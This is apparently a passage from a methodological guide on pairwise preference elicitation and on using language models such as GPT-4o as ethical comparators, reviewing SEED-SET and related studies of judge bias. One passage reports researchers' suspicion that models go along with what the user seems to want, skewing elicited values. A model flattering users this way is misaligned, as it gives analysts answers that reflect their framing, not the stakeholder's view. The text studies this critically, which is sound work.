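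*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) compares ways of choosing pairs in simulations with 15 options. The simulated users stated how many times better one option was than another, which gives more information than a simple choice. After 30 of the 105 possible comparisons, at a medium noise level, a design meant to estimate all 15 scores precisely found the best option in 60.6 per cent of runs. Choosing pairs at random did about as well, at 61.4 per cent. A rule that compared the current leader with its highest-ranked untested rivals found the best option in 68.2 per cent of runs. Asking all 105 questions would have found it in 76.1 per cent.

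A medical study shows a similar gap for a rule based on information gain. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, simulated a clinician comparing outcomes for Parkinson's disease, each described by 13 symptoms and complications. The aim was to estimate, for each type of patient, how often the outcome of one drug would be preferable to the outcome of another. The researchers compared random selection, BALD, a rule from *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) that targets predictions for chosen cases, and their own rule, which targets the treatment comparison itself. All four started with the same 20 random pairs. When the drugs differed mildly, the typical errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

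| Comparisons | Random | BALD | Targets predictions | Targets the treatment comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| 80 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 120 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 150 | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

(These are the square roots of the mean squared errors that Giordani and colleagues report.)

At 40 comparisons, BALD had no advantage over random pairs, because it was learning about trade-offs that didn't affect which drug was better. When the two drugs led to nearly identical outcomes, the three active rules performed about equally well, and all had lower errors than random selection. The grid study would waste comparisons in a similar way if every affordable plan were equally resilient. Learning how much a stakeholder values resilience would improve the model of her preferences but wouldn't help anyone choose between those plans.

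### Bayesian optimization with preference exploration

A company often has to find good plans and learn what "good" means at the same time, because each plan needs a slow simulation before anyone knows its outcome. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, designed a method for this problem called Bayesian optimization with preference exploration, or BOPE. It uses one Gaussian process to predict the outcome of each plan and another for the stakeholder's utility. On the grid, it would work like this:

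1. The company simulates a first batch of generator placements and fits the outcome model.
2. The stakeholder compares pairs of outcomes that the model predicts are achievable. She doesn't have to wait for new simulations between questions.
3. The program uses both models to pick the next batch of placements, favouring those likely to beat the best so far, and the company simulates them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the budget runs out. The stakeholder then sees the simulated outcomes and chooses one.

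For step 2, Lin and colleagues ask about the pair with the highest expected utility of the best option (EUBO):

EUBO(y₁, y₂) = the expected value of max(u(y₁), u(y₂))

They prove that, if answers contain no errors, the EUBO question is also the one that most improves the outcome the analyst would recommend after hearing the answer. If answers are noisy, the EUBO question falls short of the best question by at most about 0.43λ, where λ is the noise level in the probit formula.

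EUBO and BALD can select different pairs. Suppose both plans in a good pair have an expected utility of 1, and the gap between their utilities has a standard deviation of 1. Both plans in a poor pair have an expected utility of −1, and the gap has a standard deviation of 2. If the noise in the stakeholder's answers has a standard deviation of 1, BALD scores the good pair at 0.28 bits and the poor pair at 0.54 bits, so it selects the poor pair. When two plans have equal expected utility, their EUBO score is that utility plus 0.40 times the standard deviation of the gap. The good pair therefore scores 1.40 and the poor pair −0.20, so EUBO selects the good pair.

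A safety tester may instead want to find the outcomes a stakeholder likes least, because they show where the system fails her. The same method works if the sign of the utility is reversed. It then selects the pair whose worse member has the lowest expected utility, which here is the poor pair.

EUBO takes uncertainty into account, unlike a rule that always asks about the current favourite. According to *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026), such a rule can get stuck at a local optimum, a plan that is better than similar plans but worse than a very different one that nobody has asked about.

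Lin and colleagues tested BOPE on design problems such as vehicle safety, with simulated decision-makers who picked the worse option 10 per cent of the time. EUBO did at least as well as the other question-selection methods on every problem. BALD came close when it asked only about achievable outcomes. EUBO did worse when it could ask about any combination of measurements, because it asked about attractive outcomes that no design could produce. Similarly, a grid program that could ask about any combination might keep asking about full coverage for $10 million, even if no plan could achieve it.

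The researchers also tested three rounds of 25 comparisons against a single round of 75, and the final designs were about equally good. A company could therefore question its stakeholders just once, after the first simulations, and leave the rest to the program, but this assumes that their preferences will stay the same while the simulations run.

### When choosing pairs adaptively backfires

Unlike random pairs, adaptive pairs depend on what the analyst believes, so a mistaken belief can lead to poor questions as well as a poor fit. Keswani and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test how much this matters for moral preferences. Each condition had 50 simulated people, who answered up to 50 comparisons between cases with 3 to 15 attributes. Most of them judged cases by a weighted sum of their attributes, with weights between −1 and 1. The researchers fitted a linear model to the answers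 and measured its accuracy on 1,000 other comparisons.

They compared random selection with BALD and with a boundary rule, which asks about the pair that the fitted model finds closest to a tie. With stable, noise-free preferences and the right kind of model, both active methods beat random selection in every setting. The results were mixed when one of these assumptions failed:

| Condition | Active selection did better | Active selection did no better, or worse |
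|---|---|---|
| Preferences change during the session | BALD, in many cases with 5 attributes | Both methods, in many cases with 10 attributes and a change at comparison 20 or 30 |
| Person uses cut-offs (a decision tree) | BALD, slightly, after 30 comparisons with many attributes | Both methods, with few attributes |
| Attributes interact | Both methods, after 30 comparisons, if interactions are few | The advantage disappears as interactions multiply |
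| Attributes are missing from the model | Both methods, if few are missing | The advantage shrinks as more are missing |
| Response noise | BALD, even at high noise | Boundary rule, at high noise |
| Preference noise | Only when the noise is small | Both methods, at almost every noise level tested |

When their preferences changed, some simulated people began to use only their most important attribute, some went from one attribute to all of them, and others switched to entirely new weights. With 5 attributes and a change at comparison 10, BALD overtook random selection within 10 more comparisons when people kept only their most important attribute, and within 20 when they adopted new weights. With 10 attributes and a change at comparison 20 or 30, the active methods were no better than random selection, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session. Milder changes, such as dropping all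 but the four most important attributes, did much less harm.

Response noise, which the probit formula already allows for, was the easiest problem to handle. When its standard deviation was 2, BALD began to outperform random selection after about 20 comparisons. Preference noise, in which the weights themselves vary from answer to answer, removed nearly all of BALD's advantage. Every method had trouble learning the preferences once the noise parameter σ rose above 1. With ten attributes, a σ of 1 would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.32.

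A likely reason is that BALD favours pairs of very different outcomes whose advantages nearly cancel out. If noise is the same for every pair, those comparisons are the most informative about the weights. But preference noise grows with the difference between the outcomes, so the answers to these pairs become nearly random.

These results count against using active selection by default in ethical surveys. Between sessions, many of the kidney participants changed how much weight they gave each attribute, and many interviewees used cut-offs. But the simulated people either switched preferences all at once or redrew their weights at every question, and real stakeholders may change more gradually. Keswani and colleagues call for tests in which people answer both random and actively chosen questions. They also suggest giving recent answers more weight and including interactions in the model, although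 most such remedies require knowing the problem in advance.

### When only one number is unknown

An analyst who is willing to assume more about a stakeholder's preferences can ask far fewer questions. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, assume that the comparator judges an outcome by combining the harms to different groups in a power mean:

total harm = (w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p)

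Here s is the harm to each group, w is the group's weight and p is at least 1. The weights add up to 1, and the analyst knows them, so only p is unknown. When p is 1, the formula gives average harm, which a utilitarian would minimise. As p grows, the worst-off group counts for more, and at infinity only that group counts.

Suppose a city and a rural district have equal weights. Plan X leaves the city with 1 hour of outages a month and the district with 7. Plan Y leaves each with 5. At p = 1, X is better, with a total of 4 against 5. At p = ∞, Y is better, with 5 against 7. The totals are equal at p = 2, so a stakeholder's choice shows whether their p is below 2 (X) or above 2 (Y). The next question can divide the remaining range in the same way.

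With many equally weighted groups, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to

log(log(p_max / p_min) / ε)

where p_min and p_max are the ends of the starting range, and ε is the largest error in total harm that the analyst will accept. Halving ε adds about one question, and making it a hundred times smaller adds about seven. In experiments on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, the method needed no more than 10 questions on average to reach an error of 0.0001, and never more than 25.

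This speed comes from assuming only one unknown number and that every answer is consistent with it. The analyst has already decided how much each group counts, which may be what the stakeholders disagree about most. Someone who uses a cut-off, or thinks the company owes a district for past neglect, will still get a value of p, and the result won't show that the formula is wrong for her.

A more immediate problem in the experiments was that the early questions influenced the result. In a disaster-relief scenario, searches that started at p = 1 ended near the utilitarian value for every model, while searches that started at infinity tended to end at more egalitarian values. The precision of 0.0001 was therefore misleading. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models tend to go along with what the user seems to want, and they suggest mixing in random dilemmas. Running the search from both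 ends is an easy test for this problem, with people as well as with language models, and if the two results differ, neither is reliable.

### Rules for the grid study

Active selection is still worth using if the study can detect when it goes wrong. The earlier design allowed 26 new pairs in each of three sessions, which could be divided as follows:

| Session | Random, for fitting | Random, for testing only | Actively selected |
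|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 20 |

The program starts with 20 random pairs so that it doesn't rely on a model fitted to almost no data. Houlsby and colleagues found that BALD could perform poorly on its first few questions, and they recommend choosing those at random. Lin and colleagues began with twice as many random pairs as there were measurements, which would give eight pairs for the larger grid. Using 20 is more cautious, and it gives a stakeholder's views time to settle before her answers start to determine the questions.

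The 18 test pairs have to be random because the program chose the other pairs to suit its own model, and those pairs are often unusually hard. Accuracy on them is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the plans the company will compare. Eighteen answers give only a rough estimate of accuracy for one stakeholder. Twenty stakeholders would give 360 answers, enough to estimate average accuracy to within about 4 percentage points if the stakeholders are about equally predictable.

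The repeated pairs must stay on a fixed schedule, because BALD would almost never select a clear pair again. If a stakeholder's repeated answers shift in one direction between the first two sessions, for example towards cheaper plans, the analyst should use random pairs in place of her last 20 BALD selections and refit the model with less weight on her older answers. If she wavers mainly on pairs of very different plans, preference noise is the likely cause, and random selection is again safer.

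The rule for stopping early depends on the aim. If the company wants to find the best plan, it can adapt a rule from Calvo Pascual and Mazurek. For each rival plan, the analyst calculates the chance that it is better than the current leader by more than a tolerable amount, then adds up these chances. The analyst stops asking questions when the total falls to 10 per cent or the questions reach a fixed cap.

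Suppose the company would accept a loss that the stakeholder values at $2 million, which is 0.16 on the utility scale fitted earlier. The leader is ahead of three rivals by 0.1, 0.8 and 1.2, with standard deviations of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The chances that these rivals are better by more than 0.16 are about 26, 3 and 1 per cent, which add up to 30 per cent. The questions therefore continue, and the obvious next step is to compare the leader with its closest rival. If further answers widen that gap to 0.3 and cut its standard deviation to 0.25, the total falls to about 7 per cent and the questions can stop.

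In simulations with 11 or 15 options, this kind of rule saved 11 to 36 per cent of the questions that the cap allowed after the opening set. The rule needs a realistic estimate of the noise. At the highest noise level tested, 8 to 10 per cent of the runs that stopped early had chosen an option worse than the best by more than the tolerance when the rule began from a cautious estimate, and about 17 per cent had when it began from an estimate half as large. The company can base this estimate on its own stakeholders' answers to the repeated pairs.

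If the aim is to learn the whole utility function, the analyst can stop when no remaining pair offers much information, for instance when the best pair offers less than 0.02 bits five times in a row. This cut-off is a rule of thumb, and a badly wrong model can also meet it, so before the sessions end the analyst should use the random test pairs to check that the model predicts well. Either way, questioning stops after the three sessions at the latest. Depending on the noise level, between 30 and 72 per cent of Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's runs reached their cap without meeting the 10 per cent standard. The company should record which stakeholders' sessions ended that way, because for them the leading plan is only provisional.

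## Using a language model as the comparator: the SEED-SET system

In the grid study, each stakeholder answers 120 questions over three sessions, and few people would agree to many more. Searching through all possible generator placements on a grid can require far more comparisons, which a language model can make quickly and cheaply. Parashar and colleagues' ethical-testing system, SEED-SET, uses a language model this way. The value of the model's answers depends first on what it is instructed to do.

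### Three jobs for a model

A language model can apply a written criterion, imitate a particular person or group, or give its own moral judgment. An analyst can use the same model and the same two grid plans for all three jobs by changing only the instructions:

| Job | Example of an instruction | What the answers can show | How to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a criterion | "Prefer the plan with more coverage. If they are within five points, prefer the cheaper one." | Which plan the written rule favours | Work out the rule's answer |
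| Imitate someone | "Here are 30 choices by a resident of a neglected district. Which of these two plans would she choose?" | What she would probably choose | Compare with her answers to other pairs |
| Give its own judgment | "Which plan is fairer?" | How this model tends to answer | Ask the model again, in other ways |

When a model applies a stakeholder's written criterion, the model may apply it incorrectly, or the criterion may not match her values. The analyst can find the first error without her help, but can find the second only from her own choices.

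Imitating people requires their answers, and people in a group rarely all give the same one. *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (2025) separates tasks with an objective answer, where a model should be consistent, from tasks that depend on preference, where its answers should vary as people's do. In the earlier example of 70 customers and 30 residents of neglected districts, the cheaper plan received 66 per cent of the answers. A model that always chose the cheaper plan would match those answers but leave out the residents' view.

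A model's own judgment is evidence about the model. That judgment may not reflect a single consistent view, since Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking often failed to explain a model's choices. SEED-SET mostly has its model apply a criterion, but one test requires imitation and another leaves the model to decide what a fair compromise is.

### From a scenario to a utility

SEED-SET runs the system under test in simulation many times and uses the earlier results to choose each new test. On the larger grid, which has 30 connection points, a scenario consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions about where generators stand and 20 limits on reactive power. The work goes round in a loop:

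1. The program picks two scenarios. The first ten comparisons are random.
2. A power-flow simulator calculates the outcome of each scenario: voltage evenness, cost, priority score and resilience.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives both outcomes and the stakeholder's criterion and answers "1" or "2".
4. The program updates its models of the outcomes and of the preferences, then returns to the first step.

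Both models use Gaussian processes. The outcome model learns from the simulator and predicts the four measurements from the 40 settings. The preference model learns from the choices and predicts utility from the four measurements, with the same probit formula that Chu and Ghahramani used for people's choices. To assess a scenario that nobody has simulated, the program uses the outcome model to predict a range of likely outcomes and the preference model to estimate the utility of each.

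This split makes learning easier because the preference model has to learn how utility depends on four numbers instead of 40, and the company can train the outcome model on the simulator's results without asking anyone about ethics. The company could also reuse the outcome model for a new stakeholder, because the cost of a layout doesn't depend on who is judging it.

Parashar and colleagues use a faster approximation called a variational Gaussian process, which summarises n observations with a smaller number of points, m. It takes time proportional to n × m² instead of n³. With 10,000 observations and 100 summary points, it needs roughly one ten-thousandth of the computation. The researchers expect it to handle tens of thousands of observations.

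The probit formula assumes that mistakes are independent and happen mostly on close pairs. That may be a reasonable assumption for a person torn between two plans, but a language model might misread the rule in the same way every time. The preference model would then learn the misreading as if it were the stakeholder's view.

### The three terms of the selection formula

To choose the next pair, SEED-SET looks for scenarios with the highest value of

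V(x) = I(g(x); y) + E[I(h(y); z) + h(y)]

Here x is the scenario, y its measured outcome and z the comparator's answer. The functions g and h are the outcome model and the utility, I is the expected information gain, and E is an average over the outcomes and utilities that the models still allow. The terms do different work:

- **Information about outcomes.** The first term is large where the outcome model is unsure what the simulator will return.
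- **Information about preferences.** The second is large where the comparator's answer would reveal most about the utility function. This is the same idea as BALD.
- **Expected utility.** The third is large for scenarios that the comparator will probably favour.

*How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, an online explainer on Parashar's website, gives a formula for the first term. Each measurement contributes ½ ln(1 + σ²/η²), where σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and η is the noise in the measurement. If σ equals η for all four grid measurements, the term comes to 1.39. For a familiar scenario, where σ is a tenth of η, it comes to 0.02. When the second terms are equal, the program would choose the familiar scenario only if its expected utility were at least 1.37 higher.

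The formula adds information terms to a utility term, but utility has no natural unit. Doubling both the utilities and the noise in the answers would leave the information terms unchanged but double the utility term, so the search would spend more time on scenarios it already rates highly. Anyone who adapts the formula should try several scales to see whether the search finds different scenarios.

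### What the prompt contains

The grid prompt has four parts. The task description introduces the comparison between two ways of installing generators on a 30-point network and defines each measurement, including whether higher or lower is better. The two outcomes follow as lists of four numbers, rounded to five decimal places. The criterion is the rule that produced the circle of three plans earlier: compare priority scores first, and use cost to decide when those scores are within 0.5 of each other. Under this criterion, the model must ignore voltage and resilience. The answer format is "1" or "2", followed by a justification that refers to the numbers.

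GPT-4o writes its reply from beginning to end, so a justification that comes after the choice cannot improve that choice. The model may output "1" and then produce a plausible justification for it. A safer format would ask first for the difference between the priority scores, then whether it exceeds 0.5, and only then for the choice. The analyst could check each step.

If priority scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, three-quarters of random pairs would differ by less than the threshold of 0.5, and cost would decide them. That would probably surprise a stakeholder who asked for "priority first, cost second". Before using a threshold, the analyst should show her a few pairs on either side of it, described in units she knows.

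### What the experiments found

Parashar and colleagues ran three main tests. For each one they wrote a simple formula, the preference score, to stand in for the preferences that GPT-4o was supposed to apply:

| Test | What a scenario sets | What GPT-4o should prefer | Preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Generator sites and reactive-power limits | High priority, then low cost | Priority − 0.5 × cost |
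| Fire rescue | Positions of buildings, density of trees | High chemical damage, high risk of spread | Chemical damage + spread risk |
| Routing | Start and destination in a city | High cost, long route | Cost + length |

In the fire test, a drone surveys burning buildings and decides whether to spray each one with a toxic retardant or keep looking. A scenario has 30 settings, but only nine affect the outcome, so the search has to identify those nine. In the routing test, "cost" is higher for routes that pass close to schools and crowds of pedestrians.

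The researchers compared SEED-SET with random search, with a single Gaussian process that predicts utility directly from the settings, and, in the grid and fire tests, with two methods that learn a boundary between preferred and rejected scenarios. SEED-SET reached the highest preference score in every test. The single Gaussian process beat random search on a small grid with five connection points, but failed on the larger grid and got stuck at a local optimum in the routing test. Both boundary methods failed on both grids. Parashar and colleagues point out that these methods are designed for accurate prediction rather than for finding high-scoring scenarios, as SEED-SET is, so they were weak baselines. A version of BOPE came closest to SEED-SET. Its score followed a similar path on the small grid but levelled off lower.

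In the fire test, the search did worst when the selection formula used only its two information terms. It did better with expected utility alone, and slightly better still with all three terms. With the full formula, the search also covered a wider range of scenarios.

In each experiment, the researchers ran the whole search five times, each with a different random seed. The shaded bands in their charts show one standard deviation. With five runs, a 95 per cent interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average, slightly wider than the band, so small gaps between the curves are not reliable.

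The main result is that SEED-SET generated "up to 2×" as many optimal test cases as the other methods. According to *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, "optimal" means in the top tenth by preference score, and "up to" refers to the most favourable comparison. MIT News reported "more than twice as many", a stronger claim than the paper's. Both figures measure how well the search raised a score that the researchers wrote themselves.

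### When "preferred" means harder

The fire prompt tells GPT-4o to prefer the more difficult scenario, the one with more damage. The routing prompt tells it to prefer long routes near schools because they put the route planner under stress. Neither prompt tells it to choose the ethically better outcome, and a stakeholder who wanted to protect people would usually give the opposite answers.

It is sensible to test a system on hard cases, and reversing the sign of a stakeholder's utility would be one way to find them, but the fire criterion is not the reverse of any likely ethical view. It ignores the damage from fires that the drone leaves untreated, so its reverse would favour a scenario in which the drone sprays almost nothing and the buildings burn. The experiment shows that SEED-SET can search for scenarios that meet whatever criterion is in the prompt, but it gives the company little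 evidence about whether GPT-4o can make an ethical comparison.

The grid test has the opposite limitation. The expected-utility term in its criterion steers the search towards good plans, which serve neglected areas cheaply. *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* describes the purpose as finding the scenarios most likely to reveal ethical failures. A company looking for such failures would have to reverse the criterion, or it would mostly see cases where the system does well.

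### Two stakeholders, then four

In another grid test, Parashar and colleagues ran separate searches in which they gave GPT-4o the criteria of two different stakeholders. One cared mainly about serving priority areas and the other about low cost. The best outcome for the first stakeholder was high in both priority-area service and cost, while the best for the second was low in both. GPT-4o's answers therefore depended on the criterion, and the preference model captured the difference.

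The test with four stakeholders is harder to interpret. The prompt listed what each one cared about and asked GPT-4o to prefer the outcome that struck the fairest compromise. The researchers tried two versions:

| Stakeholder | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | Fairness, priority | Fairness, priority |
| Utility operator | Resilience, cost | Resilience |
| Community advocate | Fairness, priority | Fairness, priority |
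| Market operator | Cost | Cost |

Fairness here means evenness of voltage. The second version differed only in leaving cost off the utility operator's list. In the last 40 scenarios of each search, both cost and priority were much lower under the first version. Parashar and colleagues explain that mentioning cost twice gave it more weight.

If weight depends on how many stakeholders mention a measurement, the company can change the compromise by changing the list of stakeholders. The policymaker and the community advocate have identical entries, so merging them into one might weaken the case for neglected areas even though nobody's views had changed. The researchers had no preference score for this test and present it as a case that a handwritten score cannot capture. The wording moved the search in a predictable direction, but the fairness of the compromise rests on GPT-4o's judgment.

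A company could avoid this by asking for one comparison per stakeholder and combining the answers with an openly chosen voting rule. It would still have to decide who gets a vote, but the weights would be visible.

### How well the evidence supports the comparator

The simplest way to check GPT-4o on the grid would have been to apply the threshold rule to every pair and count how often GPT-4o's answer differed. Parashar and colleagues don't report such a count. They evaluated the searches with the preference score, which can conflict with the rule, as the circle of three plans showed. They compared that score with skill ratings from TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players. GPT-4o picked the winner of each comparison behind those ratings, so if it consistently misapplied the criterion, the ratings would be wrong in the same way.

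The results still give indirect evidence that GPT-4o's answers reflected the criterion to some degree. Random answers would not have steered the search towards high priority and low cost, or produced TrueSkill ratings that followed roughly the same trend as the preference score.

However, a search can succeed even if the comparator makes many mistakes. If a model gets one pair in five wrong at random, the majority answer over nine similar pairs will be right 98 per cent of the time. The search would move in the right direction, but anyone who relied on a single answer would have a one-in-five chance of being misled.

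The tests of robustness have the same limitation. Parashar and colleagues repeated the fire search with five temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's wording is), three prompts and three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o3 and o3-mini. They report the average preference score over the last ten rounds:

| What they varied | Final preference score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4o, original prompt, temperature 0) | 5.23 ± 0.56 |
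| Temperature | 5.40 ± 0.58 |
| Prompt | 5.26 ± 0.57 |
| Model | 5.37 ± 0.56 |

These averages are close, and the paper concludes that the method is robust to changes in the evaluator. But two models could give different answers on many pairs and still lead the search to equally high scores. With five runs per setting and a standard deviation of 0.56, comparing two settings could also miss a real difference of about 0.8.

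The changes to the prompt were mild. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote one version with a vaguer task description and another with a vaguer criterion, but the vaguer criterion still named the same two measurements and favoured higher values. When one scenario had higher values on both, the answer would have been obvious under any of the prompts. All the robustness tests used the fire problem, in which GPT-4o compared scenarios by difficulty, so none of them tested an ethical criterion.

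*How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* goes further and claims that language models, unlike people, do not contradict themselves. The cycles that Chawla and colleagues found are evidence against this. Even a perfectly consistent model may not answer as people would. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

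Parashar and colleagues also report no test with the order of the two outcomes swapped. Some other systems include this check, such as the one in *From Weights to Words* (2026), which presents each pair in both orders and keeps only the judgments that agree. The work involved no human subjects, so no stakeholder checked the grid choices.

### The travel test

One experiment did use data from real people. The TravelMode dataset records how travellers between Sydney and Melbourne chose to make the journey. Parashar and colleagues put the details of 12 randomly chosen people into the prompt and asked the model which of two further profiles was more likely to prefer flying. They then compared the profiles it selected with those of actual air travellers:

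| Average value | Real air travellers | Profiles the model selected |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 125 | 115 |
| Waiting time | 47 | 87 |
| Vehicle cost | 98 | 135 |
| General cost | 114 | 153 |
| Household income | 42 | 63 |
| Party size | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The selected profiles match the real travellers well on average travel time and party size, but their average wait is almost twice as long and their costs are more than a third higher. Their travel times also vary less, with a standard deviation of 20, compared with 50 among the real travellers.

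Parashar and colleagues attribute the mismatch in waiting times and incomes mainly to their simulator, which produced long waits and high incomes more often than they occur in reality. They may be right, but then the simulator may also explain the good matches, and the table is weak evidence about the model's choices. A better test would give the model real travellers it had not seen and count how often it predicted what they chose. That test would still concern convenience and cost, and a model that can predict who flies may still fail to predict which grid plan a resident thinks is fair.

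### Why not write the rule as code?

A basic objection to using a language model for the grid criterion is that a few lines of code can apply the same rule. The code takes almost no compute, never misreads a number, and gives the same answer whichever plan comes first. If the company already knows the rule, it also has little reason to learn a preference model from thousands of choices. It could fix the rule so that it can't produce cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and then search for good plans directly.

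A search with direct access to the preference score may not need a language model at all, and one of the comparison methods offers some support for this. Parashar and colleagues gave one of the boundary methods their preference score as its utility function. They note that it optimised quickly when they set the parameter that balances exploration against optimisation to zero, although the published comparison uses 0.3.

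Code also helps when someone wants to challenge a decision. *ExecRubrics* (2026), which turns written criteria for judging long texts into executable scoring rules, argues that people can inspect and revise these rules more easily than a model's hidden reasoning. It also warns that badly written rules can contain bias or miss valid cases.

The usual reply is that many ethical criteria, such as "balance the four stakeholders' values fairly", are too vague to code. A stakeholder may be able to describe what she cares about but not give a threshold for it. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on everyday choices, such as flights, headphones and university exam timetables. For each task, an experienced decision-maker wrote down their priorities and then ranked some of the options. In one method, a language model turned the written priorities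 into a weighted sum and revised the weights after seeing which option scored highest. In the other, the model picked winners from small batches and then chose among those winners. The weighted sum did best when the person's rankings fitted such a formula, but picking winners directly was more dependable across the tasks.

So a language model can be useful when the formula is wrong or unknown. It may also be better at comparing options than at scoring them. *LILO* (2025), a system that searches for good designs using a person's comments in ordinary language, worked better when the language model compared pairs than when it scored each option.

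But *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that a model applying a vague criterion has to settle on one interpretation of words such as "legitimate" or "appropriate". For the grid, GPT-4o must decide whether a "fair" compromise means equal gains, help for the worst-off or a small loss for everyone. The company sees only a "1" or a "2", not which interpretation GPT-4o used.

The model may also settle on the most common interpretation. *SoK* (2026), a review of automated marking of legal exam answers, describes a Thai study of a question that the marking rules did not cover. Of 26 language models, 22 gave marks in or near the range that the majority of three examiners preferred, and none gave the mark that followed from the defensible minority reading. If models treat fairness in the same way, residents with an unusual but reasonable claim, such as compensation for thirty years of neglect,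 would be the most likely to lose out.

A language model is therefore most useful for comparisons whose answers are hardest to check. For a precise rule, the company should use code instead, or at least check the model's answers against the code's. If the two agreed on 300 varied pairs, many of them near the rule's threshold, the model's error rate on similar pairs would probably be below 1 per cent.

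For a vague criterion, the analyst can write several precise versions and check where their rankings differ. Suppose the stakeholder wants the company to "serve neglected areas as well as it reasonably can for the money". One version could use the trade-off fitted earlier, $11.4 million for ten points of coverage, and another could choose the cheapest plan that reaches 70 per cent. Both rank plan A ($50 million, 80 per cent) and plan D ($45 million, 70 per cent) above plan B ($40 million, 55 per cent), so a model that picks B over either is probably misreading the criterion. The two versions rank A and D differently, so the stakeholder should decide that pair herself, and the analyst can then add her answer to the written criterion.

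### Stated limits and later work

Parashar and colleagues assume that the system does not change during testing, that stakeholders report their preferences honestly, and that those preferences stay the same throughout. The last assumption is doubtful, since many of the kidney participants shifted their weights between sessions. They also use Gaussian processes in which the relation between two outcomes depends only on how far apart they are. This suits a utility that changes at a similar rate everywhere, but not a stakeholder who thinks 69 per cent coverage fails an obligation and 71 per cent meets it.

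The SEED-SET researchers acknowledge that a language model's answers may be sensitive to the prompt and its context. They call for continuing checks, or further training of the model, to keep its judgments in line with human values, and they leave the final judgment about whether a system is ethical to people. People could also make the comparisons themselves. According to *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?*, a survey could replace the language model without any change to the rest of the system.

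MIT News reported in April 2026 that the researchers still needed to run a user study and planned one to see whether the scenarios that SEED-SET generates help with real decisions. People might find the scenarios helpful even if GPT-4o had often chosen differently from the stakeholder it represented, so the study would need to include the stakeholders' own pairwise choices to show how often the two agree. Parashar and colleagues' project page does not list a user study and describes the code as still to be released, which makes it harder for others to check GPT-4o's individual answers.

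The closest later work, by another team in another field, is *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3.5 models played the roles of people in a clinic and a hospital. In the clinic study, models playing intake staff, a doctor and a scheduler rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime. They then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging either scores alone or scores with arguments. Discussion could erase or even reverse the differences between the roles, while averaging the initial scores preserved them. This is a further reason to keep the four grid stakeholders in separate prompts.

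The hospital study resembles SEED-SET more closely. Language models assigned the perspective of patients, physicians or managers chose between pairs of simulated emergency-department plans, each described by the average wait and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. Their choices depended largely on which plan came first. Knowing the plans' outcomes improved predictions of the model's choices on new pairs in only two of the six combinations of model and role. GPT-4o may behave differently from these locally run models, but the result shows that confident "1" and "2" answers may have little to do with the outcomes being compared.

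Boresta and colleagues also calculated how the uncertainty would affect the final decision. They compared the plan that was best under the average weights with the plan that had the best worst-case result across all the weights made plausible by the models' answers. The two plans differed in 10 of 16 comparisons for the clinic and in 5 of 6 for the emergency department. A power company could do the same with its fitted utilities. If one grid plan is best under all the plausible weights, the remaining uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, the company needs better answers before it builds anything. The audit by Boresta and colleagues covers only whether the models' answers are stable and respond to the situation and the role. It includes no answers from actual patients, physicians or managers.

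## Testing a language model comparator for bias

When Boresta and colleagues had language models choose between hospital plans, the choices depended largely on which plan came first. An analyst can catch a fault like this without knowing what the stakeholder would have chosen, by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer and counting how often it does. Six tests are worth running on the grid comparator, in this order:

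| Test | What the analyst changes | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Nothing | The answers contain noise |
| Swap | Which plan comes first | Position affects the choice |
| Relabel | "1" and "2" become "A" and "B", or trade places | The label affects the choice |
| Reword | The phrasing of the criterion, but not its meaning | The result depends on one phrasing |
| Reverse | "Which is better?" becomes "Which is worse?" | The model leans towards one answer whatever the question |
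| Change an irrelevant detail | The name of a district, for example | Information that the criterion excludes affects the choice |

Repeating the same question comes first because it shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. If a model departs from its usual answer one time in ten, two runs of the same question will disagree 18 per cent of the time. Noise alone would therefore produce 18 per cent disagreement in a swap test that compares single answers.

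### Repeating the question

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose between two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6 per cent of choices differed from the model's most frequent choice for that task, giving a repeat stability of 86.4 per cent. People were about as stable on the controversial kidney pairs, although the tasks have little else in common. The models were almost perfectly stable on many tasks, but each had eight on which more than 20 per cent of its choices differed from its most frequent one.

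Yagubyan randomised which answer came first, so these figures mix noise with any effect of position. A test that keeps the order fixed measures the noise alone. The study also estimated that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average, and 15 for the most variable tasks, to have a 95 per cent probability of matching the verdict from all 50. Extra runs reduce random errors, but they do not help when the model misreads a rule the same way every time.

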